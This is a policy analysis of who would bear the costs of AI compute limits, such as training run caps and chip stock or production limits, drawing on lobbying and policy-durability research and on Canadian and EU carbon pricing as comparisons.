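For now, other work would probably replace the training demand lost to a run cap. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Google's output reached 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, seven times as many as a year earlier, according to a speech cited in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). During this shortage, a cloud company that lost a training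 customer could rent the same chips to someone serving users. If the shortage ended, chip sellers would risk losing much more from a run cap.

Investors in the developers have a more direct stake. OKdiario's *NVIDIA depende de un puñado de gigantes* (2026) contrasts profitable companies such as Microsoft and Amazon with OpenAI and Anthropic, which still need huge amounts of capital to develop models and get computing capacity. A cap would remove one of investors' main reasons to supply that capital.

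Customers would lose the better models that larger runs might have produced. OpenAI's products have around a billion users, so this loss could be the largest. But it is the least visible, because users cannot compare today's service with a model that the limit kept from being trained.

### What a production cap would do to chipmakers

AI chips depend on a few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make the chips Nvidia designs. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies memory and advanced packaging as the bottlenecks on production in 2025. By May 2026, memory had grown to almost two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, on Epoch's figures. The memory makers therefore have as much reason as TSMC to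 care about a limit on chips.

Nvidia has the most obvious stake. Its data centre business brought in $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That was 93% of the company's revenue and more than double the year-earlier figure. Nvidia's net income for the quarter was $65.3 billion.

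A production cap would not necessarily reduce that income. Nvidia keeps about $75 of every $100 in sales after paying the direct costs of its products. If a cap halved the number of chips it could sell and the price of a $100 product rose to $175, Nvidia would earn $150 on each instead of $75, and its total gross profit would stay the same. Buyers of computer memory have accepted increases of this size in a shortage. Contract prices rose 80–90% in a single quarter going into 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*. A mild production cap could therefore raise the profits of the companies it restricts, as a cartel would, unless the government auctioned the production permits and kept the extra money.

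A cap strict enough to stop the world's stock of AI computing power from growing, however, would cost Nvidia most of its main business. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock is growing at the same rate, next year's sales would equal 1.5 times the computing power now in use. If a fifth of the stock wears out each year, a cap that allowed only replacement would limit sales to 0.2 times the stock, a cut of 87%. The price would then have to rise almost sixfold for Nvidia to earn the same gross profit, and few customers could pay that.

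Nvidia's contracts would determine how much of the loss reached its suppliers. At the end of October 2026, Nvidia had committed to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, and $203 billion of that falls due in its 2028 fiscal year. The latest increase came mainly from multi-year memory agreements. If a production cap left these contracts in force, Nvidia would have to pay for memory it could not use. If the law released Nvidia from them, the memory makers would bear the loss.

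TSMC and the memory makers could move some of their capacity to other products. High-bandwidth memory takes up 23% of the industry's memory wafer output, according to TrendForce figures cited in the same paper, and factories could use much of that capacity to make memory for phones and laptops. People who buy these devices now compete with AI companies for memory, so they would gain from a production cap. Like AI users, they are a diffuse group and just as unlikely to campaign.

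### Who buys and owns the chips

Nvidia's customers are nearly as concentrated as its suppliers. Hyperscalers paid it $60.1 billion in the latest quarter, 56% of its data centre revenue. In the previous quarter, one direct customer accounted for 16% of total revenue, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for that quarter, so this customer spent about $15 billion. Over the half-year, three direct customers provided 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue, or $78 billion in total. Five customers owed about 70% of the money due to Nvidia, OKdiario reported.

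Nvidia does not identify these customers, and the largest may not be hyperscalers. Chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a firm that assembles servers for someone else, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Ownership figures avoid this problem. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. About three-quarters of Google's share consists of chips it designed itself, so a limit on Nvidia's production alone would constrain Google much less than its rivals.

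Hyperscalers have also planned for much more growth. According to Epoch, their capital spending quadrupled between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and early 2026. Meta alone expected to spend $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026. A stock limit would prevent part of this investment and could strand data centres still under construction.

But a hyperscaler also rents out chips it already owns, and a stock limit could raise the rent it charges. If it earns $10 billion a year from renting out chips and the limit raises rents by 30%, it would collect another $3 billion a year without buying anything. However, it would lose the profit on the chips it had planned to add. A company that expected to double its capacity would probably lose overall, while one that had finished building might gain.

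Meta has so far used its chips mainly for its own products, but in mid-2026 it was planning to sell spare computing capacity. SpaceX already rents some of its data centres to Anthropic and Google. A stock limit would hurt both companies as AI developers but benefit them as suppliers of computing capacity.

### Who uses them

The five frontier developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The Decoder (2026), citing Epoch's database, reported that the world's total stock had just passed 15 million. If users' losses under a stock limit are proportional to the compute they use, these developers would bear about two-fifths of the losses, and OpenAI alone almost 12%.

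Their true share is probably larger, because a limit on the stock hurts those who expected to expand. OpenAI added about 1.36 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold that year, it gained about 9 million, and OpenAI accounted for 15% of that gain. The developers that a run cap restricts would also be among the biggest losers from a limit on chips.

The remaining three-fifths is harder to divide. Hyperscalers use some of it to choose advertisements, recommend videos and answer searches. Cloud customers rent some, and Chinese companies and many smaller owners hold the rest. Epoch says it cannot rank the hyperscalers' three main uses (cloud rental, their own AI laboratories, and AI in their existing products), so it is impossible to say what fraction of the loss would reach ordinary businesses.

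The cost to an individual user would be small. If OpenAI spends half of its $50 billion compute budget on serving a billion users, each user accounts for about $25 a year. A 30% rise in the price of compute would add $7.50. Many users pay nothing, so OpenAI might tighten the limits on free use instead of charging them. Businesses that run AI agents all day would pay much more.

Scarcity would affect some customers sooner than others. A large developer with a multi-year contract might pay the old price until it expired, while a start-up that rents by the hour would pay the new price immediately. Cloud companies also have reason to reserve scarce chips for their largest customers, whose business is worth the most.

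Universities would be in a weak position. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes research groups that lack the hardware to reproduce or check claims about frontier models. Some depend on free credits from cloud companies, which could cut those credits once paying customers were waiting for the same chips. But under a run cap, most universities would lose nothing, since they don't train models large enough to reach it, and the gap between their models and the largest ones would stop growing.

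A production cap would keep countries without large data centres from catching up with those that already have many chips. The effect on China would depend on whether the cap covered Chinese manufacturers. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast assumes no sales of data centre compute to China, so a limit on American chips alone would take away little that Chinese buyers still expected to get.

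A limit on data centre capacity would benefit some people who don't use AI, because it would leave more of the grid for others. Marciniak cites housing projects in London that have faced delays in areas where data centres compete for electricity.

### The two limits compared

The table combines these estimates for a cap of about 10^26 FLOP per training run and a limit on the chip stock that allows only replacement. The shares do not add up to 100% because losses to chip sellers and users overlap: a price increase that hurts users can compensate sellers.

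| Group | Members | Share of loss under a run cap | Share of loss under a chip stock limit | Already organised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 5 to 10 | Most of the direct loss | About two-fifths of users' loss | Yes |
| Chip designers and their suppliers | A few at each stage | Little while chips are scarce | Most of sellers' loss | Yes |
| Hyperscalers | 5 | Some rent from developers | Large loss of planned growth, partly offset by higher rents | Yes |
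| Smaller cloud companies | Many | Some rent from developers | Loss of most chances to expand | Partly |
| Business customers | Millions | Delayed access to better models | Part of the other three-fifths of users' loss | Through general associations |
| Universities | Thousands | Almost none, with a possible gain | Small in total but large relative to their budgets | Yes, mostly for other purposes |
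| Individual users | More than a billion | Delayed access to better models | A few dollars a year each | No |

Google and Meta each appear in two of these groups, as frontier developers and as hyperscalers. Nvidia sells chips and has also trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. So fewer separate companies have a large stake than the table suggests, perhaps fifteen or twenty for the stock limit.

### How the form of the stock limit changes the answer

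The table is based on a limit on production, but a limit on holdings would fall on fewer companies. If the five hyperscalers own 71% of about 15 million H100-equivalents, they average 2.1 million each. A ceiling of one million per owner would bind most of them and hardly anyone else. The hyperscalers over the ceiling would have to sell chips or stop buying them, and smaller cloud companies could buy those chips instead. This rule would concentrate costs about as much as a run cap does.

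Limits on cluster size can affect owners of much smaller clusters. Miotti's and Aguirre's plans set strict ceilings and also regulate clusters below them through licences or monitoring. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, regulation begins at 10^17 FLOP per second in Miotti's plan and 10^18 in Aguirre's, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s. Many companies and some universities own clusters of that size. They would keep their chips but pay for paperwork and inspections, which would be a small cost for each owner.

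A freeze on new data centre sites would spare existing owners, and Nvidia could keep selling them replacement chips. The cost would fall more heavily on newcomers. Nvidia's sales to smaller clouds, industrial companies and other businesses reached $47.5 billion in the latest quarter, nearly three times as much as a year before, while sales to hyperscalers grew by 71%. Many of these smaller clouds and businesses would have nowhere to put more chips unless they rented space from an established owner.

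### Who could organise against each limit

The companies with the largest stakes already have trade associations. American chip companies belong to the Semiconductor Industry Association, equipment makers to SEMI, and owners of data centres to the Data Center Coalition. Business customers can turn to the US Chamber of Commerce, and research universities to the Association of American Universities, though computing is a small part of what either organisation does. All five could lobby against a stock limit as what Olson calls a by-product of their other work.

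Members of a trade association might disagree about which limits to oppose. If a limit on AI chips freed capacity at TSMC, a company that designs phone chips could gain, while Nvidia would lose. An owner of full data centres could welcome a freeze on new sites, but a competitor that already had land and building permits would fight it. Associations often take weak positions on issues that divide their members, and the largest companies would then have to lobby for themselves.

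The companies could easily afford to campaign against a limit. American lobbying reports give a company's total spending across all issues, so they don't show how much a hyperscaler spends on lobbying about chips as opposed to taxes or privacy. Earnings are a better guide to what it could spend if a limit threatened its business. The campaign in the earlier worked example cost $200 million, which Nvidia earned in about seven hours of its latest quarter. The same campaign would cost OpenAI 0.4% of its 2026 compute budget.

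If users' losses follow their share of compute, OpenAI would lose more from a stock limit than the hyperscaler in that example, which had enough at stake to pay for a campaign alone. Google has a similar stake to OpenAI's as a user and a larger one as an owner. Nvidia would have more to lose than either company from a strict production cap. A limit could therefore face powerful opposition even if small customers did not organise.

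Most of the cost of a chip stock limit therefore falls on a few firms, and the rest is spread across many people. The premise holds better for run caps if legislators set them near the frontier. On these figures, a stock limit has no clear political advantage under Olson's theory, because it would provoke both the leading developers and the chip industry and raise prices for millions of voters. A freeze on new sites, which gives existing owners a reason to support it, comes closest to avoiding organised opposition.

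## Statistical studies of which laws pass and which last

Nvidia or OpenAI could easily pay for a campaign against a compute limit, but the richer side does not always win. Political scientists have measured how often it does, and others have tracked which laws last after they pass. Most of their data cover ordinary legislation in the US Congress, on subjects such as Medicare payments and trade with Cuba.

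### Money and the status quo

For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) drew lobbying organisations at random from official disclosure reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue they had most recently dealt with. They chose this method to avoid a sample made up of famous victories. It produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. After more than 300 interviews, they sorted the main participants into 214 "sides", each a set of people who wanted the same outcome, and followed the issues for about four years.

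Policy stayed the same on 68 of the 98 issues after two years and on 58 after four. Of the 40 issues where it had changed by then, 27 saw a significant change and 13 a modest one. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute this pattern to scarce attention. Most proposals never get enough of it, but politicians who do take up an issue have little reason to stop at a small adjustment.

This advantage of the status quo helps the opponents of both compute limits equally, because neither limit exists yet. Once a limit became law, the advantage would help its defenders and protect whatever number was in the law. A developer that wanted a higher run cap and a regulator that wanted a lower one would both have to get the law changed.

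Money made little difference to which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of the issues where the researchers could compare spending, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47%. In the published version of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. One reason is that wealthy groups tend to attract wealthy opponents. Another is that most sides include both rich and poor groups, which win or lose together.

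Only 19 issues had a large imbalance of resources. Policy changed on one of the seven issues where the defenders of existing policy were much richer, and on five of the twelve where the challengers were much richer. In a statistical model of all the sides, moving a defending side from the 20th to the 80th percentile of resource advantage raised its chance of keeping the existing policy for two years from 76% to 94%. The same move raised a challenger's chance of success from 17% to 32%. After four years, the effect was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for challengers.

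A fight over a run cap could easily be one of the unbalanced cases, since the developers have far more money than the organisations that want to restrain them. The average result for 98 issues is then a poor guide, unless another industry opposes the developers. Carmakers opposed refiners in this way when the Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted sulphur in petrol by 90%. Refiners had to install expensive equipment, and many small refineries in the West expected to go bankrupt. They lobbied hard but lost, because carmakers had joined environmentalists in support of the rule. Developers just behind the frontier might similarly support a run cap.

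The administration's position mattered more than money. When the administration wanted a change, the defenders' chance of keeping the existing policy for two years fell from 88% to 29%. When it opposed a change, the challengers' chance of success fell from 24% to 6%. These estimates rest on only 12 and 18 issues respectively, but the differences are large. For either compute limit, winning over the White House would probably help more than matching the industry's budget.

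One of the 98 issues was a tax with a diffuse cost, a 3% charge on telephone bills. Phone companies paid for the entire campaign to abolish it and recruited dozens of citizen groups, so the opposition had money and public appeal. Congress kept the tax. The Treasury stopped collecting it on long-distance calls in 2006, but only after losing in court.

### Whose preferences count

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a less reassuring conclusion about organised money in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and those at the 90th income percentile, recorded the positions of the most powerful lobbies, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

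When Gilens and Page put all three influences into one model, the preferences of the affluent and the positions of organised groups had large effects, while the preferences of average citizens had almost none. The Systemic Justice Project (2014) puts a policy's chance of becoming law at 45% when the rich support it. In Gilens and Page's figures, the chance falls to about 18% when only a fifth of the affluent support it. So even the rich fail to get most of the changes they want, which is further evidence of the status quo's advantage.

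Critics doubt that the data can separate the influence of the rich from that of the middle class, because the two groups' preferences had a correlation of about 0.78 across the 1,779 proposals. Bashir (2015) argued that a model with two such similar inputs can badly understate the influence of average citizens. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 proposals, or about 90%. On the other 185, the rich got the outcome they wanted 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

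The rebuttals weaken the claim that average citizens have no influence, but they mostly do not affect the estimate for organised groups. That estimate is the relevant one here because the companies that would pay for a run cap are an organised interest. It conflicts with the other large study, in which Baumgartner and colleagues found that sides with more members from *Fortune* magazine's "Power 25" lists were no more successful than others. Gilens and Page chose their lobbies partly from the same lists.

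Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) offers a way to reconcile the two studies' findings. A few entrenched groups may influence which policies the government adopts, even though the total resources of opposing sides cancel out. The samples also differ. Sunlight Foundation's *American Oligarchy* (2014) describes the 1,779 proposals as high-salience, meaning that the public had heard of them, whereas many of the 98 lobbying issues were obscure.

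### Prominence and the power of diffuse groups

Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business influence depends on how closely voters are watching. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters follow this subject, so politicians and journalists deferred to company managers' expertise, and the managers generally got the rules they wanted. Executive pay is just as technical, but it angers people, and managers had less control over the outcome once it was in the news.

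Like Olson's theory, this account implies that developers would be strongest in the technical stages of a run cap. A chip stock limit would also have quiet stages, such as defining an AI chip and listing exempt users.

The 98 lobbying issues give his argument some support. Baumgartner and colleagues grouped the issues into four levels by the attention they received from the press and government, and found no statistically significant relation between attention and policy change. But policy changed on 19 of the 34 issues in the upper two levels (56%) and on 21 of the 64 in the lower two (33%). Merging levels after seeing the results makes a difference look more convincing than it is. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because journalists give an issue more attention when change seems likely. The figures also don't show whether business won or lost.

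Gunnar Trumbull disputed Olson more directly in *Strength in Numbers* (2012), a set of case histories about consumer policy. He found that diffuse interests often win even though they are hard to organise. A claim on behalf of all consumers needs less defence than one from a narrow industry, which has to explain why its private gain is good for the public. Activists, officials and companies therefore form coalitions around a diffuse interest, which gives each of them legitimacy.

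Either side in a dispute over compute could use this strategy. Supporters of a run cap can speak for everyone it would make safer, and opponents of a stock limit can speak for patients, students and small firms while chipmakers pay for the campaign, much as the phone companies did. Such coalitions have done fairly well against business. In the lobbying study, business won on nine of eleven issues against labour unions, but on only nine of sixteen against citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations.

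### Repeal, amendment and the first ten years

Lobbying rarely ends when a law passes. On 87 of the 98 issues, it continued after the first two years of the study, and in many of these cases the government had already acted.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied how long federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 lasted in *After Enactment* (2010). A programme was more likely to end when the party balance in Congress had shifted since its creation. Eric Patashnik, citing their work in an interview with the Niskanen Center, said that a programme has a 4–5% chance of ending or changing form in each of its first ten years. At that rate, about 34–40% of programmes would end or change form within ten years.

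Most of these programmes give money or services to recipients, who then have a reason to defend them. A compute limit would have no such recipients, though owners of scarce chips might defend it. It could therefore be more fragile than the average federal programme, especially in its early years.

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) examined when Congress amends significant laws. They argue that a law's later stability is affected by the politics of the Congress that enacted it, in particular whether party control of government was divided and how far apart the House and Senate were. They count amendments that strengthen a law as well as those that weaken it, so their outcome is not quite the same as durability. If Congress lowered a run cap to keep up with better training methods, the law would count as changed even though the limit had survived.

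Outright repeal is rare. Jordan Ragusa studied it in *The Lifecycle of Public Policy* (2010), using landmark laws from 1951 to 2006. He later extended the work with Nathaniel Birkhead in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, which lists 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) found that repeals cluster when a united party takes power after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans did in 1994. According to their LegBranch summary, *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* (2015), changes in the membership of Congress do more to explain new laws, while the strength of the majority party does more to explain repeals.

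A limit that voters associate with one party would therefore be at risk from the next united majority of the other party, whoever was paying for it. A limit that exists only as an agency's decision is even easier to remove. In 1997, the Interior Department decided that a mining company could have only one processing site for each claim, a numerical limit whose cost fell on a single industry. The companies couldn't get Congress to overturn it, but they won an exemption for one large mine, and appointees of George W. Bush later rescinded the policy.

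The same administration kept the Clinton-era limit on sulphur in petrol and extended it to diesel. Both rules put their costs on one industry, so concentrated costs alone cannot explain why only the sulphur limit lasted.

### Why some reforms take hold

Patashnik's own explanation concerns how a law affects the groups around it. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), he examined what happened to general-interest reforms after enactment in six policy areas, including taxes, farm subsidies and airline deregulation. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes these reforms as laws passed on behalf of the general public, often against powerful interests and without organised support.

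Before a reform, an industry, an agency and a few congressional committees have usually settled into an arrangement that suits them all. If the reform leaves this arrangement in place, the same lobbyists can return to the same committees and recover their losses gradually, through small changes to the law. If the reform breaks up the arrangement, some of the old interest groups split or disappear and new ones form. The IBM Center for The Business of Government quotes Patashnik, who calls this "creative destruction" among interest groups.

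Investment then makes the change hard to undo. Companies buy equipment, sign contracts and choose business models that pay off only while the new rules remain. Each decision increases what they would lose if the rules were reversed, so after a few years even firms that never wanted the reform may lobby to keep it.

Airline deregulation fits this account well. Until 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress removed these powers in stages and closed the board. New airlines entered the market, some old ones failed, and the survivors rebuilt their networks around large hub airports. Passengers and small towns still complained about the results, but the agency that had run the old system was gone and the airlines no longer had a common interest in restoring it.

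The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks in return for lower rates. The congressional tax committees and the lobbyists kept all their powers and clients, and few companies made investments that depended on a simple tax code. Congress raised the top rate in 1990 and 1993 and added new tax breaks in the following years.

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 expanded health insurance for the elderly and spread the cost over millions of them, charging more to those with higher incomes. According to the IBM Center, they objected to paying premiums immediately for benefits that would come later, and their protests led Congress to repeal the law in 1989, little more than a year after it passed.

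This counts against the prediction that a chip stock limit will survive because no small group gains much from its repeal. Older Americans, though, already voted and belonged to large associations, and they could easily see the charge. A rise in the price of AI services would be less visible than a new premium, and $7.50 a year is less than many of the elderly had to pay. But the timing would be similar, since users would pay at once for protection against a danger that might be years away and that they would never see averted.

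Political scientists call such effects policy feedback. *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) distinguishes feedback that strengthens a law's support from feedback that undermines it, and recommends that analysts predict, before a law passes, which kind it will produce. The original Medicare programme produced the strengthening kind. Patashnik and Zelizer call it a tremendous political success, though it never led to the coverage for other groups that some of its sponsors had hoped for.

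Concessions that help a law pass can make it easier to dismantle. Scheffler (2024) calls this an enactment-entrenchment trade-off and applies it to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law. Congress or the courts have repealed or cut back several of its main provisions, some before they took effect.

The act imposed a concentrated cost on one industry by taxing makers of medical devices. It also included a tax on expensive employer-provided health plans, a diffuse cost that would have fallen on millions of workers. Congress suspended the device tax after three years, repeatedly postponed the health plan tax, and repealed both on the same day in December 2019.

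On Patashnik's account, a chip stock limit has one advantage over a run cap, which is that more companies would adapt to it in ways that are hard to reverse. Under a run cap, developers keep their clusters, engineers and lobbyists, and could start a larger run the day after repeal. Under a limit on chip production, TSMC and the memory makers would turn factory lines over to other products and sign contracts with new customers, which would take time and money to reverse. Owners of existing chips might also borrow against the higher rents. After five years, several industries could have something to lose from repeal. A run cap would need a similar change among developers, such as dismissing the teams that prepare very large runs.

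The mechanism is plausible, but evidence from six policy areas cannot establish it. Companies invest on the basis of a new rule when they expect it to last, so heavy investment may partly reflect that the reform was already secure. Testing whether investment itself helps reforms last would require comparing reforms that looked equally secure at the start but led to different amounts of investment.

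### A direct test of concentrated and diffuse costs

The table lists what each study measured and how it treated the distribution of costs.

| Study | Cases | Outcome | Concentration of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgartner and colleagues | 98 lobbying issues | Policy change after two and four years | Not classified |
| Gilens and Page | 1,779 proposals from opinion surveys | Adoption within four years | Not classified |
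| Culpepper | Takeover rules and executive pay | Whether managers got the rules they wanted | Cases about one concentrated interest |
| Trumbull | Histories of consumer policy | Whether diffuse interests won | Discussed case by case |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | Federal domestic programmes | Survival and spending | Not classified |
| Maltzman and Shipan | Significant federal laws | Amendment | Not classified |
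| Ragusa and Birkhead | 89 major repeals | Timing of repeal | Not classified |
| Patashnik | Reforms in six areas | Survival, erosion or reversal | Mostly concentrated, through the choice of cases |

None of the statistical studies tests whether a law is easier to pass or to keep when its costs are concentrated. Baumgartner and colleagues came closest by recording whether each side's proposal would raise or lower spending by people and organisations outside government. But they used the same code whether a cost fell on a few companies or on millions of households.

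Researchers could build on their work to test directly whether proposals with concentrated costs succeed more or less often than those with diffuse costs. The public archive for the 98 issues holds about 258,000 files, including bills, testimony and press releases, and Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues revisit the same issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to see whether the winners are still winning. Adding the distribution of costs to these records would make a good pilot study, but 98 issues are too few for a full test. If half had concentrated costs and half had diffuse costs, researchers could reliably detect only a difference in success rates of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting a difference between 30% and 40% would take about 700 proposals.

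For each proposal, whether or not it passed, coders would estimate the number of payers and the largest payer's share of the total loss. Olson's condition for a payer acting alone depends on that share, which can't be recovered from the average loss. The coders would also record how visible the cost was, how soon it began, and whether the payers already had an association. They would have to work from documents written before the vote, without knowing the result. Otherwise, they might describe the losers as disorganised because they had lost.

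The dataset would also need a measure of strictness, such as the share of existing activity a rule would forbid. It would need to include the president's position, press coverage and any recent disaster.

To measure durability, researchers would need to record a law's status separately for every year after enactment. Haselswerdt (2014), in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break*, notes that Congress can repeal a programme, amend it, underfund it or expand it beyond what its creators planned. For a limit, researchers would also record exemptions, missed revisions and failures to enforce. A sample of ordinary lobbying issues would probably contain few bans and quotas, so they would have to seek these out, including in American states and other countries.

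## Limits on pollution and fuel: when producers pay and when everyone pays

Pollution control includes many of the bans and quotas that studies of ordinary lobbying leave out. Canada and the European Union also allow something close to an experiment on who should pay, because each adopted two prices on carbon dioxide, one for heavy industry and one for the fuel that households burn. Each pair had the same aim and the same government, so there are fewer possible explanations for a difference in how the two prices fared.

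### Canada ended one carbon price and kept the other

Canada's federal fuel charge began in 2019 at CA$20 per tonne of carbon dioxide and rose to CA$80 in 2024, when it added about 18 cents to a litre of petrol. Fuel producers and importers paid the charge, according to Mondaq's *Canada’s Carbon Markets In Transition*, but it raised the prices people paid for petrol and heating.

The government returned most of the money to households as a rebate. Parliament's budget officer calculated that most families received more than the charge itself cost them, yet surveys found that many Canadians underestimated the rebate or did not know about it. Drivers saw the price of petrol every week, while the rebate arrived as a bank deposit four times a year, and its official name did not mention carbon until 2024.

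The charge began to weaken in October 2023, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended it for three years on home heating oil, which is common in the Atlantic provinces. Other regions demanded the same treatment, and the Conservative opposition campaigned to "axe the tax". Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau as Liberal leader, scrapped the charge on his first day in office in March 2025 (Castanet, *Feds unveil new climate strategy with no details on Canada's emission commitments*), and it ended on 1 April. Fear of losing an election may explain the repeal, but a change of governing party cannot, because the Liberals had introduced the charge themselves.

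The industrial carbon price is still in force. A large emitter pays only for emissions above its sector's standard. Suppose a plant emits a million tonnes a year and the standard allows it 800,000. At the 2026 price of CA$95, the plant pays CA$19 million, or an average of CA$19 for each tonne it emits. Cutting one more tonne still saves it the full CA$95, so the standard lowers the plant's bill without removing its incentive to cut emissions. Ministers have defended the price by pointing to its small effect on households. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Government of Canada launches engagement to strengthen industrial carbon pricing* (2025) cites studies that found "virtually no impact on families".

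The industrial carbon price is still in place, but governments have weakened it. Saskatchewan paused its industrial programme on the day the fuel charge ended. In December 2025, Alberta let companies invest in their own projects instead of paying and allowed some smaller emitters to leave the system. The market price of Alberta's carbon credits fell as low as CA$17, according to Global News' *Feds didn’t push carbon price backstop in Alberta in show of co-operation* (2026). The federal government could have imposed its own system on Alberta but negotiated instead. In May 2026, it lowered the national price planned for 2030 from CA$170 to CA$115.

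In return, Alberta agreed to a minimum price for credits of CA$60 from 2030, rising to CA$110 in 2040, with each government providing up to CA$600 million to protect investors against low credit prices, according to Mondaq's *Future Of Canada’s Carbon Markets Anchored By Canada-Alberta MOU Implementation Agreement* (2026). Michael Bernstein, who heads the policy group Clean Prosperity, told The Canadian Press in comments carried by Global News that the deal was weaker than the earlier plan on paper but stronger in practice, because he did not think the earlier plan would have worked.

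Canada also proposed a cap on the total emissions of its oil and gas producers. This was closer to a strict run cap than either carbon price was, because it set a ceiling for one wealthy industry. The industry wanted the cap dropped, and the government signalled in its November 2025 budget that it would drop it. Concentrated payers had accepted a carbon price with generous terms, but they defeated this cap before it took effect.

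### Europe's two carbon markets

The European Union's Emissions Trading System (ETS) has run since 2005 (Xinhua, *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden*, 2026). It covers power and industry, and about 10,000 installations had to pay for their emissions in 2025 (El País, *Los Vientisiete dan su visto bueno para fijar de una vez*, 2025). Regulators cap total emissions and issue allowances for that amount. Companies must hand over one allowance for every tonne they emit and can trade allowances with one another.

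Governments gave away nearly all the allowances in the early years. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes the two usual ways of deciding how many each company gets. Under grandfathering, a company receives allowances equal to its past emissions multiplied by a fraction that shrinks over time. At a fraction of 0.9, a plant that used to emit 100,000 tonnes receives 90,000 allowances. Under benchmarking, a company receives allowances equal to its current output multiplied by what an efficient producer would emit per unit, so a clean steelworks may receive more allowances than it uses and can sell the rest.

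Using a free allowance still costs a company money, because the company could have sold it instead. Free allocation compensates companies without changing the cap on total emissions. It also let European power companies raise electricity prices to reflect the market value of allowances they had received for free. Since 2013, most of these companies have had to buy their allowances. Both before and after that change, households paid part of the cost through their electricity bills, usually without seeing a separate charge for carbon.

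The ETS has survived for over two decades, but for part of that time it barely restricted emissions. The recession after 2008 left companies with a surplus of allowances, and from 2012 to 2017 the price was mostly below €10. Legislators later tightened the system. In July 2026, an allowance cost almost €79, according to Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026), and emissions in the sectors the ETS covers have roughly halved since 2005.

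Since then, the pressure has been to relax the cap. In July 2026, the European Commission proposed slowing the cap's annual decline, now 4.3%, to 3.7% from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036. Steel, cement and similar industries would receive free allowances until 2038 instead of 2034. They would get 80% of these allowances upfront if they planned to invest in cutting emissions, and the rest once they had invested.

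Industry is divided over these changes. Sweden, Finland and Denmark resisted a weaker system because their factories had already invested in cleaner production, according to RMF24's *Tusk walczył, żeby ETS nie dobijał przemysłu. Droga do odroczenia ETS2 otwarta*. Patashnik's theory predicts this kind of support for an existing rule. RMF24's *Polska wróciła do walki o ETS2. Chce wykorzystać rewizję unijnych przepisów* reports that ministers hoped to agree their position on 11 December 2026 and begin final talks with the European Parliament early the next year.

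The second market, ETS2, will cover heating and road fuel. Fuel suppliers, not households, must buy the allowances, according to the European Commission's *About the ETS2*. HFW, a law firm, cites the Commission's estimate of about 11,400 such suppliers. The two markets therefore have about the same number of legal payers, and this number cannot explain why ETS2 has had more trouble.

The EU's second emissions trading system (ETS2) gives fuel suppliers no free allowances, and they will probably pass the cost on in prices that voters watch closely. An allowance price of €45 would add about 10 cents to a litre of petrol before tax. Part of the revenue will go into a Social Climate Fund of at least €86.7 billion for 2026 to 2032. The fund can pay for insulation, cleaner vehicles and some temporary income support, but only for vulnerable households and very small businesses, so many drivers will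 pay more for fuel and get nothing from it.

ETS2 was due to begin in 2027, but in March 2026 ministers and the European Parliament postponed it to 2028, according to ICAP, an international forum on carbon markets. In October, ministers doubled the number of allowances that regulators can release when the price exceeds €45, from 20 million to 40 million (The Brussels Times, *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch*).

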